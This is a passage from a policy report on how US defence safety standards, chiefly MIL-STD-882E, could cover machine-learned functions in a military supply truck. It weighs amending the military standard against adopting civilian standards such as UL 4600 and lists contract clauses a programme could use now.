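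Engineers on a British version of the supply truck would therefore not need permission to replace code analysis with something more suitable, as American engineers would. They would have to persuade a reviewer that their evidence was good enough, and the outcome would depend heavily on the reviewer. The Nimrod's safety case showed that this process can fail badly. MIL-STD-882E makes it harder to substitute a persuasive document for required work, but it can also require work that provides no evidence about a learned model.

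### The case for amending the military standard

DoD's risk acceptance system depends on MIL-STD-882E. The standard's four risk levels determine which official must sign off on a risk, and local rules such as the Air Force's refer to these levels by name. If a civilian standard replaced MIL-STD-882E, DoD would have to rewrite these rules and retrain the people who use them. During the change, two programmes might rate the same accident on different scales.

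The military standard covers weapons as well as vehicles, and DoD can change it without waiting for an outside committee. The 2023 amendment took less than four months from finished draft to publication. An amendment on AI could be equally short if it only allowed a named set of tasks in place of code analysis for learned functions, required a fresh safety assessment after retraining, and set conditions for using measured error rates.

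But the comparison with 2023 is limited, because adding a definition and an example to a list is much easier than agreeing how much evidence makes a neural network acceptable, which was left unfinished in 2021. DoD has also known about the gap since at least January 2021. If the AI changes have to wait for agreement on all 62 gaps, contractors may deliver several generations of learned models before the rules are issued.

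### The case for adopting civilian standards

Besides the legal preference for civilian standards, DoD has practical reasons to use them. Companies that build self-driving cars and airliners employ many of the engineers who understand learned functions, and their standards committees can draw on accident and road data that DoD lacks. A supplier that already follows UL 4600 would not have to prepare separate documents for the army, and allied armies could use the same evidence when they bought the truck.

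The rejection of GEIA-STD-0010A is weaker evidence against this course than it looks. Several of the ten criteria closely resemble features of MIL-STD-882E, such as its risk matrix, hazard tracking and ranking of safeguards, so the existing standard had a large advantage. None of the criteria mentions machine learning, so a document could meet all ten and still give the truck's engineers no way to assess the detector.

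Civilian bodies can also write standards for defence contracts. In February 2026, ISO published a new edition of a systems engineering standard for defence programmes (ISO, 2026). Its detailed requirements are meant mainly for agreements between buyers and suppliers. The IEC, another international body, briefed the working group in April 2023 on IEC 63187, a system safety standard for complex systems and defence.

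There are still strong objections to replacing DoD's standards entirely with civilian ones. No civilian road standard covers a missile, and none provides for a general to accept a High risk on behalf of soldiers. DoD would be only one of many participants when a committee revised the text. The aviation committee's record also gives little reason to expect civilian bodies to finish sooner.

The mixture the charter allows is the most promising choice. MIL-STD-882E would continue to govern hazards, risk ratings and signatures, and a short amendment would refer to civilian methods for evidence about data and models. DoD would keep its acceptance system and could replace a reference when a better method appeared. Someone would have to check that the cited methods fit together, since each comes from a different industry and defines terms such as "validation" differently.

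### What a contract can do now

The truck's programme doesn't have to wait for the working group. It could write a contract that:

- cites MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, and names the tasks for functional hazard analysis, participation in testing and safety verification;
- specifies the work that will replace code analysis for the detector, such as the Navy's fourteen tasks, after the service has approved it;
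- requires a safety case on the lines of UL 4600, with arguments about the training data and records from trucks in service;
- gives the government access to the data, the model and the logs that testers need to check that case;
- states the edition of every standard it cites, and who decides whether to move to a newer one.

The last item matters because the truck may stay in service for ten years. If MIL-STD-882F appears in the third year with a finished AI index, the programme will have to decide whether to reassess the detector under the new rules. Without a clause on new editions, the contractor could charge extra for that work or refuse it, and the army might keep using a 2012 method on a recently retrained model.
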